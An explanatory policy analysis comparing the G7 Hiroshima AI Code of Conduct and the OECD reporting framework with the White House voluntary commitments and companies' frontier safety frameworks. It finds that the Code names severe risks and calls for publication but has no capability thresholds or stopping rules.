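# The G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct and the OECD Reporting Framework: How They Carry AI Developers' Risk-Management Practice

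## What are the Hiroshima Code of Conduct and the OECD reporting framework?

The Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems (the Code) is a list of eleven voluntary actions for organisations that build the most capable AI systems. The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large industrial democracies, published it on 30 October 2023. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, opened the reporting framework, a public questionnaire in which organisations describe how they apply the Code. The OECD launched a revised version 2.0 in May 2026.

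Both texts come out of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which the G7 began in May 2023 to work on advanced AI. Around the same time, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, were writing their own safety policies. In such a policy, a company names a few severe dangers, tests its models for them, and commits in advance to particular steps if the tests go badly. The G7 and OECD texts cover some of the same dangers but address a much larger set of organisations, and it is not obvious how much of the companies' if-then approach they include.

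### Why neither text is law

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. *The Group of Seven*, by the German Federal Ministry of Health, describes it as an informal forum without its own administration. Its decisions have no legal force, though the ministry notes that other countries and international organisations look to them because of the members' combined political and economic influence.

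The Code's text appears in Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Documents of Achievement*. In it, the G7 calls the Code "voluntary guidance" and leaves each jurisdiction free to implement the actions in its own way. The G7 also asks organisations to follow the actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", so the Code was partly a stopgap until legislation arrived.

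The reporting framework is a questionnaire that the OECD runs at the G7's request. The respondents are companies and other organisations, not states, and a developer that never files a report breaks no rule. The framework therefore differs from a Decision of the OECD Council, which binds every member state that does not abstain, according to the OECD's guide to its legal instruments.

### From the Hiroshima summit to version 2.0

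At their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, the G7 leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) and to hold its discussions by the end of the year. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported on 20 May that the leaders had suggested five topics: governance, intellectual property, transparency, foreign information manipulation and responsible use. The list was only illustrative, but it did not include weapons development or cyberattacks. The severe risks that occupy frontier developers do not seem to have been the starting point, although they were in the text by October.

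On 30 October 2023, the G7 leaders issued a statement welcoming the Code and a shorter set of Guiding Principles for developers, and called on organisations to commit to the Code (G7, 2023). This was two days before the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit, which the leaders mentioned in their closing line.

In a statement on 1 December 2023, the G7 digital and technology ministers combined an OECD report on generative AI, the Guiding Principles, the Code, and a set of cooperative projects into the Comprehensive Policy Framework (G7, 2023). They also promised a proposal for "monitoring tools and mechanisms" to help organisations stay accountable. That promise led to the reporting framework.

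Under Italy's 2024 presidency, G7 ministers set out the next steps in *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*, an annex to their Trento Declaration of 15 March. They pledged to find ways to monitor how organisations that choose to commit to the Code apply it. The monitoring was meant to foster accountability and to help them understand the Code's "impact and effectiveness".

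The OECD then piloted a draft questionnaire. The Italian presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024) dates the pilot from 9 July to 6 September 2024 and counts 20 organisations from 10 countries. (The ministers' statement of October 2024, as quoted in the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Hiroshima AI Process*, gives 19 July as the first day.) Participants included developers of advanced systems, start-ups, academic bodies, and firms that sell AI compliance and auditing services.

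Version 1.0 of the reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025. The OECD (2025) named thirteen companies that had already pledged to complete it. Seven were Japanese and six were American, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The OECD asked for the first reports by 15 April and accepted later ones on a rolling basis. It published 25 reports that year.

Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026, at an event alongside a G7 ministerial meeting in Paris. The OECD (2026) presented it as a way to reach organisations other than large model developers, particularly small and medium-sized firms. Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September 2026, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. The OECD plans a fuller analysis of reports submitted by 15 January 2027.

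Support among governments has also spread beyond the G7. In May 2024, Japan started a Friends Group for countries that back the process, and by March 2026 CAIDP counted 66 countries and regions in it.

### The Code and the Guiding Principles

The Guiding Principles of October 2023 are eleven short statements for developers. The Code covers the same eleven subjects but adds detail on what a developer might do about each. In December the G7 ministers added the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, which repeats the eleven principles for everyone who designs, deploys, provides or uses advanced AI. It also has a twelfth, on digital literacy and on sharing information about emerging risks.

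The Code is more detailed than the principles on security. The sixth principle is a single sentence about investing in robust security controls, while the matching passage of the Code covers storing model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) in a secure environment, limiting who can access them, and running a programme to detect insider threats. An office that only subscribes to a chatbot has no weights to protect. The ministers allowed for this by saying that everyone should apply the principles "when and as relevant and appropriate", and that some elements make sense only for developers.

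About a month after it published the Code, the G7 began widening its audience through a separate document, but it left the Code addressed to developers. The OECD built its questionnaire on the Code's eleven actions.

### Who may report, and where the reports appear

Eligibility depends on location. Under the OECD's rules an organisation must have its base in a jurisdiction that meets one of three conditions:

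- it is a member country of the OECD;
- it is a member of the Global Partnership on AI, an initiative of governments that has since joined forces with the OECD's own work on AI;
- it adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding set of principles.

Organisations of any size can take part in the reporting framework, in practice with any kind of AI. The Code is for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems". *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution study, reports that the OECD's definition of an advanced AI system for the questionnaire is a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Read literally, this definition includes spam filters. The study also describes the framework as open to organisations that deploy such systems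 as well as those that develop them.

On its entry page for participants, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the OECD now invites developers, deployers and providers to use version 2.0. More than 50 organisations have pledged to do so. The OECD (2026) list includes OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, as well as the fashion retailer Zalando, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school.

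The OECD publishes every report in full on its AI website, oecd.ai. The site also lists the names and logos of organisations that commit to the Code and complete the questionnaire, under a label called the HAIP Brand. The OECD says that the listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance, and its staff check reports for completeness but not substance.

### The five parts of a frontier safety framework

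A frontier safety framework is a frontier developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, what results trigger action, and what action follows. Companies word and arrange these policies differently. A complete one has five parts:

1. Named severe risks. The developer identifies the dangers it is worried about, such as help with biological weapons or with large cyberattacks.
2. Capability thresholds. For each danger it describes a level of ability in the model that would make the danger serious, and it tests whether a model has reached that level.
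3. Safeguards tied to the thresholds. Reaching a given threshold commits the developer to given measures, for example output filters, restricted access, or stronger protection of the model's weights.
4. A stopping rule. If the safeguards are missing or do not work, the developer holds back the release, or stops training, until they do.
5. Publication. The developer makes the policy public, so that outsiders can compare what it does with what it promised.

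In a fictional example, a developer called Larkfield names biological weapons as a severe risk. Its policy includes a test in which forty people without laboratory training plan a difficult procedure on a harmless stand-in organism, twenty using the model and twenty using only a search engine. The model reaches the risk threshold if it doubles the success rate. With Larkfield's new model, nine of the twenty produce a workable plan, compared with three in the search-engine group, so Larkfield must add a filter that blocks such requests. It then hires people to attack the filter, which is called red-teaming, and they get past it in an afternoon. Under the policy's stopping rule, Larkfield may not release the model until the filter holds. Larkfield published the policy before training began, so a journalist or regulator who learns of the failed filter knows what the company is supposed to do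 next.

The second, third and fourth parts depend on one another. Without a threshold, Larkfield would have had a test result but no particular duty to act on it. It could also have launched despite the embarrassment of a broken filter if it had no stopping rule. Naming the risk matters too, but a company can do that without committing itself to anything.

Real policies are less tidy than Larkfield's. Many thresholds are qualitative rather than numerical, and companies vary in how firmly they commit to stopping. The developer also writes its own policy and can rewrite it. Both these policies and the Code are voluntary, so the lack of legal force does not by itself make the Code the weaker text. The comparison depends on what each document commits an organisation to do once the organisation has chosen to follow it.

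### Dilution and generalisation

Drafters dilute an idea when they adopt it but drop the part that obliges anyone to act on it. They generalise it when they keep that obligation and apply the idea to more organisations or more risks.

Larkfield's policy would be diluted if a group of governments turned it into guidance that AI developers should pay attention to biological risks and take appropriate measures. The guidance would still mention the risk and would cover more companies, but Larkfield could release its model with the broken filter, call the filter an appropriate measure, and claim to have followed the guidance. The policy would be generalised if the governments instead extended it to banks that score loan applications with AI, and added unlawful discrimination to the list of risks. Each bank would have to state in advance what gap in error rates between groups of applicants it would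 tolerate, and withdraw the system if the gap was larger. Little of the biology would remain, but the policy would keep its threshold, required response and stopping rule.

The drafters have diluted the idea if an organisation could find the danger, do nothing effective about it, and still truthfully claim to follow the text. Typical signs are a risk with no level attached, a measure with no condition that triggers it, and qualifiers such as "as appropriate" that let the organisation decide whether to act at all. Evidence that the drafters have generalised the idea has to include both a wider scope and a condition with a consequence that an outsider could identify. Flexible wording does not by itself show dilution, since a rule that effort should match the size of the risk can still bind an organisation that has to state its risk levels beforehand.

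The check needs some adjustment for a questionnaire, which only obliges developers to answer, so the content of the questions matters most. If the OECD asks which test result would lead a developer to withhold a model, a developer without such a threshold has to admit that publicly or leave a visible gap, which puts some pressure on it to act. But almost any developer can answer yes if the OECD asks only whether it tests for risks.

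The verdict can also differ from part to part. A text might keep publication intact, broaden the named risks, and omit thresholds, so judging the whole text requires examining each of the five parts separately.

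## What does the Code ask developers to do about risk?

The G7's eight-page *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* has a preamble and eleven numbered actions, each with a one-sentence instruction and some explanation. Actions 1 to 6 cover finding, reducing and reporting risk, and they contain most of what a frontier developer would recognise from its own safety policy.

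### Testing before and after release

Action 1 is the longest. It calls for "appropriate measures" to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks across the AI lifecycle, from design and training to release and later use. In practice, an organisation should:

1. test the system with a mix of methods, such as red-teaming, using both its own testers and independent outsiders;
2. run these tests in a secure environment and at several checkpoints in the lifecycle, in particular before release;
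3. reduce the risks that the tests uncover, so that the system does not pose "unreasonable risks";
4. try to make datasets, processes and development decisions traceable, which helps the testers;
5. document the measures and keep the technical documentation up to date.

The G7 left the practical terms open, so "independent external" testing could mean a specialist team with weeks of access to an unfiltered model, or a consultant spending an afternoon with an ordinary account. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published three days before the Code, gave much more detail on what companies' safety policies might contain. It suggested giving outside evaluators enough time, versions of the model without safety mitigations, and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). It also described testing in stages, starting with older or similar models before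 the training of a new one begins.

When they design their tests, organisations "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate". The G7 lists seven:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as systems that make it easier to develop, acquire or use weapons, including for non-state groups;
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, though the G7 notes that these abilities also have defensive uses;
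- risks to health or safety, including the effects of tool use and of interaction between systems, for example where a system can control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- risks to society, communities and individuals, such as harmful bias, discrimination and violations of privacy law;
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation and harm to privacy;
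- chain reactions, in which one event does considerable damage to a whole city, field of activity or community.

The Code's list includes weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication, which also appear in companies' frontier safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these frameworks. It was published by METR, a research organisation that helped to develop the idea of them. The most common dangers were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and some companies also covered autonomous replication. Discrimination, which the Code also lists, was rare, although NVIDIA and Cohere both included a form of it. The Code's list is therefore wider than most companies' lists, but it leaves out automated AI research, unless "training other models" counts.

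The G7 did not rank the seven risks. It added that organisations commit to work with others to mitigate them, "in particular systemic risks", but did not define that term.

Action 2 covers the period after release. Organisations should monitor for vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse, and take "appropriate action". The G7 encourages them to keep records of reported incidents and to consider bounties or prizes for outsiders who report weaknesses. It gives no examples of what a developer should do about a serious finding, but the UK Government paper suggests that the developer might update its safeguards, temporarily limit access to the model, or roll back the deployment.

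### Reports on models, policies for organisations

Actions 3 and 5 both call for publication, but of different documents. Under Action 3, a developer should publish a transparency report for every significant new release. The G7 suggests including:

- details of the evaluations for safety, security, societal and human-rights risks;
- the model's capabilities and its significant limitations;
- an assessment of its effects on society, such as bias or loss of privacy;
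- the results of red-teaming that tested whether the model was fit to leave development.

The last item implies that somebody decides whether the model is fit. The G7 asks for the test results but not the threshold they must meet. A model used only internally would not seem to need a report, since it is not released.

Action 5 is about the organisation as a whole. The G7 expects organisations to set up and disclose policies for governing AI and managing its risks, update them regularly, and train staff in them. A frontier safety framework is an organisation-wide document of this kind. The UK Government paper similarly distinguishes "model-agnostic" information, about a company's general risk processes, from "model-specific" information.

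For Larkfield, the fictional developer in the previous section, the Action 5 document is the policy on biological weapons that it published before training. The Action 3 document is the later report on how much the new model helped novices and how quickly red-teamers broke the filter. An outsider needs both to check whether Larkfield followed its policy. But Action 3 does not cover comparing a model's results with the developer's policy. Larkfield could publish a vague policy and a detailed report, and readers could not tell whether the results should have stopped the release.

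Action 4 covers sharing information with other developers, governments, civil society and academia. This information can include evaluation reports, dangerous capabilities (intended or not) and attempts to get around safeguards. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), a study of what developers disclose before release, concludes that the Code and similar voluntary frameworks "require" signatories to share information on potentially dangerous capabilities. "Require" seems too strong for the Code, because the sharing is "as appropriate", it has no deadline, and the G7 does not name an authority to receive the information.

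### Protecting the model's weights

Action 6 is probably the most concrete of the eleven. The G7 asks for secure storage of model weights and limited access to them, physical security, an assessment of cybersecurity risks, a process for managing vulnerabilities, and regular reviews. The protections for the weights are meant to prevent unauthorised access and any release that the organisation has not approved.

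Under the Code, organisations' programmes for detecting insider threats should be "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". This is one of the few benchmarks in the Code, and it depends on each organisation's existing practice. A company with weak protections for its trade secrets could therefore meet it with equally weak protections for its model weights.

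METR found that developers commit, in their frontier safety frameworks, to protecting models with more dangerous capabilities against more sophisticated thieves. Action 6 of the Code calls for cybersecurity that is "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved", but it does not tie stronger protection to any particular test result.

The other five actions have less to do with severe risk. Action 7 asks for watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated content, where technically feasible. Action 8 is about research and investment in safety, and Action 9 is about using AI in areas such as climate change, health and education. Action 10 encourages work on international technical standards, and Action 11 covers data quality, personal data and intellectual property.

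### How the wording sets the strength of each duty

ISO, the international standards body, reserves "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for permission in its drafting guidance. The G7 need not follow this convention, but its choice of verbs is still informative. The Code never uses "shall" and uses "must" only once, in a sentence about states' human-rights obligations. It uses weaker verbs for organisations, and several phrases qualify them further.

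| Wording | Examples | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "commit to" | Devote attention to the seven risks; invest in safety research | A promise, mostly of effort |
| "are expected to" | Establish and disclose risk-management policies | A clear expectation, with no consequence for failing to meet it |
| "should" | Publish transparency reports; store weights securely | A recommendation |
| "are encouraged to" | Consider bounties for reported flaws; share research | An option |
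| "as appropriate", "where feasible" | Which of the seven risks to consider; what to share with authorities | The organisation decides whether or how far the duty applies |
| "commensurate to the risks" | All eleven actions | Effort should grow with the risk, as the organisation assesses it |

The G7 Code mostly uses its firmest verb, "commit", for attention, cooperation and research. For example, an organisation commits to think about biological weapons when it designs its tests, but not to any particular result. The Code also uses many qualifiers. "Appropriate" occurs five times in Action 2, which is only a heading and a short paragraph.

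It is also unclear who is committing to the Code. Governments wrote the sentences that begin "organizations commit to". *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) points out that companies did not sign on to the Code as they had to some national commitments. They offered looser support instead. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) quotes a November 2023 statement in which Anthropic "supports" the Code and expects it to inform the company's practices. The OECD later made this somewhat clearer by listing organisations that commit to the Code and complete the questionnaire.

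"Commensurate to the risks" is more specific than the other qualifiers. The law firm Clifford Chance, in *Business and Human R(AI)ghts* (2023), traces the phrase to the OECD's guidance on due diligence, the checks that a business makes for harm in its operations and supply chains. Under that guidance, a business deals first with the most severe and most likely harms, and its measures should be proportionate to their severity and likelihood. On this reading, a developer could not address a serious weapons risk with only a line in its terms of use. The firm also sees an advantage in general wording, because the same text can suit businesses of different sizes in different countries.

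The risk-based approach is defensible because it can call for strict measures. If a risk is large enough, the only proportionate measure may be to keep the model off the market. But the Code lets developers judge how large a risk is and does not ask for their criteria in advance, so the approach calls for strict measures only from a developer that has judged the risk to be large.

### The Code against the five-part test

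The Code has two of the five parts of a frontier safety framework: named severe risks and publication. It has no capability thresholds, no safeguards tied to them, and no procedure for stopping.

The G7's entry on weapons describes systems that "lower barriers to entry" for weapons development, but does not specify how much lower the barriers have to be before a developer must act. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, addresses the same risk and sets a threshold. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI then does not deploy the model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

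Company thresholds also rely on unquantified terms such as "meaningful". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticises them as largely qualitative and lacking the measurable terms that consistent enforcement would need. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve policies, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. It would be unfair to expect more precision from the Code than the companies have achieved. But even a qualitative threshold requires a developer to say whether its model has crossed it, and the Code never requires that.

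The Code contains safeguards, and in one respect it is stricter than a threshold policy. Larkfield's policy might allow light protection of a model's weights until the model reached a dangerous level, whereas Action 6 recommends secure storage for every advanced AI system from the start. However, the Code does not set a point at which the protection has to increase.

The G7 governments could have found a model for the missing parts in the UK Government paper of 27 October. It describes companies setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific mitigations at each one, and preparing to pause if a model reaches a threshold before the mitigations are in place. It recommends defining each threshold through observations specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met it. However, the government offered these practices as options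 and did not mandate any combination of them. The paper was also meant for "a very small number of AI organisations at the cutting edge", while the G7 was writing for a larger group that included universities and public bodies.

In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) largely support the Code but argue that its "lack of specificity" limits its practical use. They point out that its definition of advanced AI systems is unclear and includes no criterion such as computing power or training data size. They propose sorting systems by their potential for harm and creating standard formats for transparency reports and for sharing incidents. Sorting systems would bring the Code closer to setting thresholds, since each category could have its own measures, while standard formats would only make the reports easier to compare.

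### Is "not acceptable" a stopping rule?

In one sentence of the preamble, the G7 comes close to setting a stopping rule. It calls certain ways of developing or deploying advanced AI systems "not acceptable" and says organisations should avoid any that weaken democratic values, do particular harm to people or communities, make terrorism easier, encourage criminal misuse, or create "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights. The summary of the Code in AGORA (2023), an online collection of AI governance documents, describes this as a ban, with the phrase "Prohibits harmful AI applications".

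This reading has some merit. The sentence covers development as well as release, and it isn't qualified by "as appropriate". It also rules out flagrant cases. For example, a developer could not plausibly claim to have followed the Code if it released a model without any safeguards after its own tests showed that the model would let an amateur carry out a chemical attack.

It is less clear whether the remaining risk in Larkfield's case is "substantial". The model helped novices to plan the procedure, and the filter failed. Larkfield could argue that a plan for a harmless organism is far from a weapon, and that few users will attack the filter. A critic could reply that a few are enough to cause harm. The Code does not settle the argument, because it does not specify how likely or how large a harm has to be, or whether to judge the risk before or after safeguards. It also uses three words for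 size ("substantial" in the preamble, "unreasonable" in Action 1 and "significant" in Action 4) without defining any of them.

A vague standard can still bind people. Laws against dangerous driving do not need to name a speed, because a court decides what was dangerous. Under the Code, the developer assesses the risk, decides whether it is substantial, and chooses the response. (Habuka and Socol de la Osa note that soft law of this kind can serve as a reference in contracts or influence liability rulings. A judge might then interpret the sentence, but probably only after something had gone wrong.)

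Without an outside judge, it matters a great deal that a developer sets its criteria before it sees the results. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024 agreed to set their own thresholds in advance and, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the text, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below them. A company can set a lenient threshold, but it is harder to move that threshold unnoticed after a bad test result. The Code's preamble does not ask developers to state thresholds in advance, so the "not acceptable" sentence describes outcomes they should avoid without obliging them to stop at any particular test result.

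The OECD's AI principles have a similar gap. *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* also uses the word "unreasonable" for the risks that systems should not pose. It adds that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. Unlike the Code, it therefore recommends keeping the means to stop a system, but it does not settle when to use them.

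### The reply that the Code was a stopgap

A defender of the Code can answer that the G7 never meant it to do this. The preamble presents the actions as interim guidance, and the Code as a living document that the G7 will review and update. The science was also immature in 2023. The UK Government conceded in its paper that nobody was likely to be able to define tests that would reliably detect every identified risk. The G7 members had about five months between the Hiroshima summit and publication, and would have struggled to agree on how much help with a biological weapon was too much.

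More detailed rules followed in some places. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a voluntary framework that supports compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories to the Code of Practice commit to defining measurable risk tiers, according to the extracts in METR's comparison. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk.

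This reply is convincing about the missing numbers but less so about the missing procedure. The G7 could have let developers choose their own thresholds and still asked each of them to state one in advance, along with what it would do on reaching it. A UK Government press release of 27 October, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, had already described firms setting out beforehand the level of dangerous capability at which they would slow or pause their work, and it reported that several were putting this approach into practice. The stopgap argument also works only for developers that the newer rules cover, which depends on where they operate.

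## Which parts of the Code came from AI companies' own commitments?

Much of the Code repeats, often word for word, a set of promises that seven American AI companies made at the White House in July 2023. The G7 took most of the Code's list of risks from those promises, along with its passage on insider threats and some of its wording on transparency reports. It added material on human rights, democracy, data and technical standards. Neither text contains capability thresholds, although Anthropic, one of the seven companies, published a policy built around them in September, a month before the Code came out.

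### The White House commitments

The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to:

1. test major new models with internal and external red-teaming;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders;
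4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. develop ways to identify AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
7. prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July commitments that mentioned particular models covered only generative models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien thought it notable that the White House had explicitly targeted frontier models. Eight more companies signed in September, including IBM, Nvidia and Cohere. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the White House then changed the threshold to each signatory's own most advanced model. The reason was probably practical,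 since few of the new signatories were likely to build a model more powerful than GPT-4.

The G7 did not adopt either cut-off, and the Code has no exemption for models already on the market.

All eight commitments have a counterpart in the Code. Red-teaming appears in Action 1, rewards for reporting weaknesses in Action 2, public reports in Action 3, information sharing in Action 4, model weights in Action 6, labelling of AI content in Action 7, research in Action 8 and global problems in Action 9. Only Action 5 (risk-management policies), Action 10 (technical standards) and Action 11 (data and intellectual property) have no direct counterpart among the commitments.

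### Five risks in the same order

The companies promised to pay attention to five kinds of risk when designing their red-teaming. The G7's list of seven risks starts with the same five, in the same order. The table compares four of them, along with the two main passages on security.

| Subject | White House, July 2023 | G7 Code, October 2023 | What the G7 changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use" | "lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors, for weapons development" | Added nuclear risks and non-state actors |
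| Cyberattacks | "aid vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | "enable vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | Replaced "aid" with "enable" and called the capabilities "offensive" |
| Physical systems | "the capacity to control physical systems" | "the capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure" | Added infrastructure, and risks to health and safety generally |
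| Self-replication | "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'" | "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" | Added the training of other models |
| Model weights | "in an appropriately secure environment to reduce the risk of unsanctioned release" | "in an appropriately secure environment with limited access" | Added unauthorised access, and dropped the focus on unreleased models |
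| Insider threats | "their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets" | The same words | Turned limits on access to weights into an example |

The overlap is longer than these extracts show. The two cyber items share 27 consecutive words, including the concession that such abilities might have "useful defensive applications", and the passages on insider threats share 20 consecutive words. The G7 text also shows signs of hasty editing. Its weapons item is missing a comma ("design acquisition, or use"), and "Risks from models of making copies of themselves" looks like a reworked version of a smoother sentence.

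The fifth risk changed the most. The companies had listed "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination". The G7 extended this to individuals and communities and added violations of the law, including privacy and data protection law.

The comparison may also explain why governments wrote that organisations "commit" to things, and in one sentence referred to "organizations making these commitments". The G7 seems to have kept the wording of a signed pledge in a text without signatures. The White House text uses "companies making this commitment" throughout, which makes sense there because the companies had agreed to it.

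### What became softer

The G7 widened the list of risks but loosened what organisations promise to do about them. In July the companies said they would "ensure that they give significant attention" to the five risks. In the Code, organisations "commit to devote attention" to the seven "as appropriate". The Code drops the word "significant" and lets each organisation decide which risks deserve attention.

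The change is clearest for rewards. The companies committed to set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for outsiders who disclose weaknesses, or to include AI systems in their existing bounty programmes. The G7 copied the phrase but only encourages organisations to consider such schemes. If Larkfield, the fictional developer from the earlier sections, had signed the July text, it would have needed a bounty programme, but under the Code it could consider one and decide against it.

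The G7 also weakened the commitment on public reporting. The companies committed to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope, while the Code says only that organizations "should" do so. The White House text listed evaluations of dangerous capabilities among the reports' contents, as far as a company could responsibly disclose them. The corresponding item in the Code covers evaluations for safety, security, societal and human-rights risks but does not specifically mention dangerous capabilities, which appear instead under Action 4, on sharing information.

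On security, the companies promised to restrict access to unreleased weights to staff "whose job function requires it", while the G7 asks only for "limited access". The companies also agreed to treat these weights as core intellectual property, but the Code omits this. The omission matters because the benchmark for insider-threat protection is the protection an organisation gives its most valuable secrets. Larkfield might guard its customer contracts closely and its weights loosely. The July text would have put the weights in the same class as the contracts, but under the Code Larkfield could dispute that they belong there.

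Other edits made the Code broader than the companies' commitments. The companies committed to red-teaming for major public releases, while the G7 recommends testing at several points in the lifecycle and monitoring for misuse after release. The G7 also extended security measures to algorithms, servers and datasets, and extended the labelling of AI content beyond audio and images.

The July commitments were not especially strict. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* criticises their wording as often vague and lacking clear criteria for success. To score the signatories, the researchers had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own. The White House text also has no capability thresholds, no safeguards that depend on them and no stopping rule. Although the G7 weakened some promises to act, it had no if-then structure to remove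 from this source.

### What the governments added

The last two of the Code's seven risks have no equivalent in the White House's July text. One is the threat to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation. The G7 almost certainly added this item, since the July text does not mention democracy, human rights or disinformation, and all three fit the G7's own agenda. *広島ＡＩプロセスについて* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, reports that in April 2023 the G7's digital ministers affirmed a shared vision of trustworthy AI based on democratic values and listed disinformation among the topics for their talks on generative AI.

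The other is the risk of a chain reaction that harms "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". It is not in the White House text, and its origin is less clear. The wording is awkward and unlike that of the other items, so it may be a late proposal from one delegation or a translation. It could equally have come from an existing document on disasters or infrastructure. No published draft seems to show who proposed it.

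Governments also supplied most of the Code's references to other international texts:

- The OECD AI Principles. In the preamble, the G7 presents the Code as building on these principles, which OECD governments adopted in 2019. The OECD also wrote a background report on generative AI for the Hiroshima process.
- Human rights. The G7 reminds states of their obligations under human-rights law and refers companies to the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and to the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises.
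- Technical standards. The July signatories mentioned standards bodies mainly in connection with labelling AI content. In Action 10, the G7 extends such work to testing methods, cybersecurity and public reporting.
- Data and intellectual property. Action 11 covers training data and copyright. Intellectual property was one of the five topics that the G7 leaders had suggested in May.

The development goals have a more mixed origin. Action 9 connects AI to the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals, which the companies had not mentioned. But the companies had already promised to work on society's "greatest challenges", with climate change, early cancer detection and cyber defence as examples. The G7 kept climate and replaced the other two with global health and education. It also kept most of a phrase about helping people understand the "nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact" of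 the technology. The link to the UN goals may also have come from an American proposal. A week after the White House announcement, the US secretaries of state and commerce argued that AI could speed up progress towards those goals (Blinken and Raimondo, in *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly*).

Action 5, the closest of the eleven to a frontier safety framework, goes beyond anything in the July text because it asks for a published organisation-wide policy, though the G7 left the contents of that policy open. In July the companies had promised only to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in their reports on models.

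### Capability levels: the idea the G7 left out

By October 2023 there was a published example of what a more specific policy might contain. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first document of its kind. Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Scaling*, explain that Anthropic modelled it on the biosafety levels that laboratories use. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) according to what they can do in tests:

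- ASL-1 is for systems with no risk of causing a catastrophe, such as a chess program. They need no special measures.
- ASL-2 is for models with early signs of dangerous ability, such as unreliable information about biological weapons. Anthropic put its own models here at the time. They need basic cybersecurity, channels for reporting vulnerabilities, and tests for the warning signs of ASL-3.
- ASL-3 is for models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or have a low level of autonomy. They need stronger security, strong measures against misuse, and intensive red-teaming by experts.
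- ASL-4 was still undefined, and Anthropic promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

Each level required containment measures for the dangers of merely possessing a model, chiefly theft, and deployment measures for what users might do with it. Anthropic also committed to pause development if adequate safeguards were not in place. The policy therefore had all five parts of a frontier safety framework, though some were provisional.

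The British government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* groups its thresholds and pauses under the heading "responsible capability scaling". Anderson-Samways and colleagues count 27 recommended practices under that heading and focus on seven they consider vital, including informing the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold.

The G7 took up none of this in the Code, and no matching phrases suggest that it borrowed from Anthropic's policy.

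The British paper can hardly have been a source for the Code, since it came out only three days earlier. The G7 had already agreed on a draft of the Guiding Principles for public comment by 9 October, according to the timetable in *広島AIプロセスの検討状況と今後の進め方* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. But the United Kingdom belongs to the G7, so at least one member government was working on capability thresholds while the group was finishing the Code.

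No G7 government appears to have publicly explained the omission of thresholds, so any explanation is partly guesswork. The simplest explanation is that the drafters started from the July commitments, which had no thresholds, and somebody would have had to propose adding them and persuade the other members. Reuters reported that October that the EU was leading on regulation while the United States and Japan preferred a lighter approach. A rule about when to stop developing a model would have been hard to add to a voluntary text that needed everyone's agreement.

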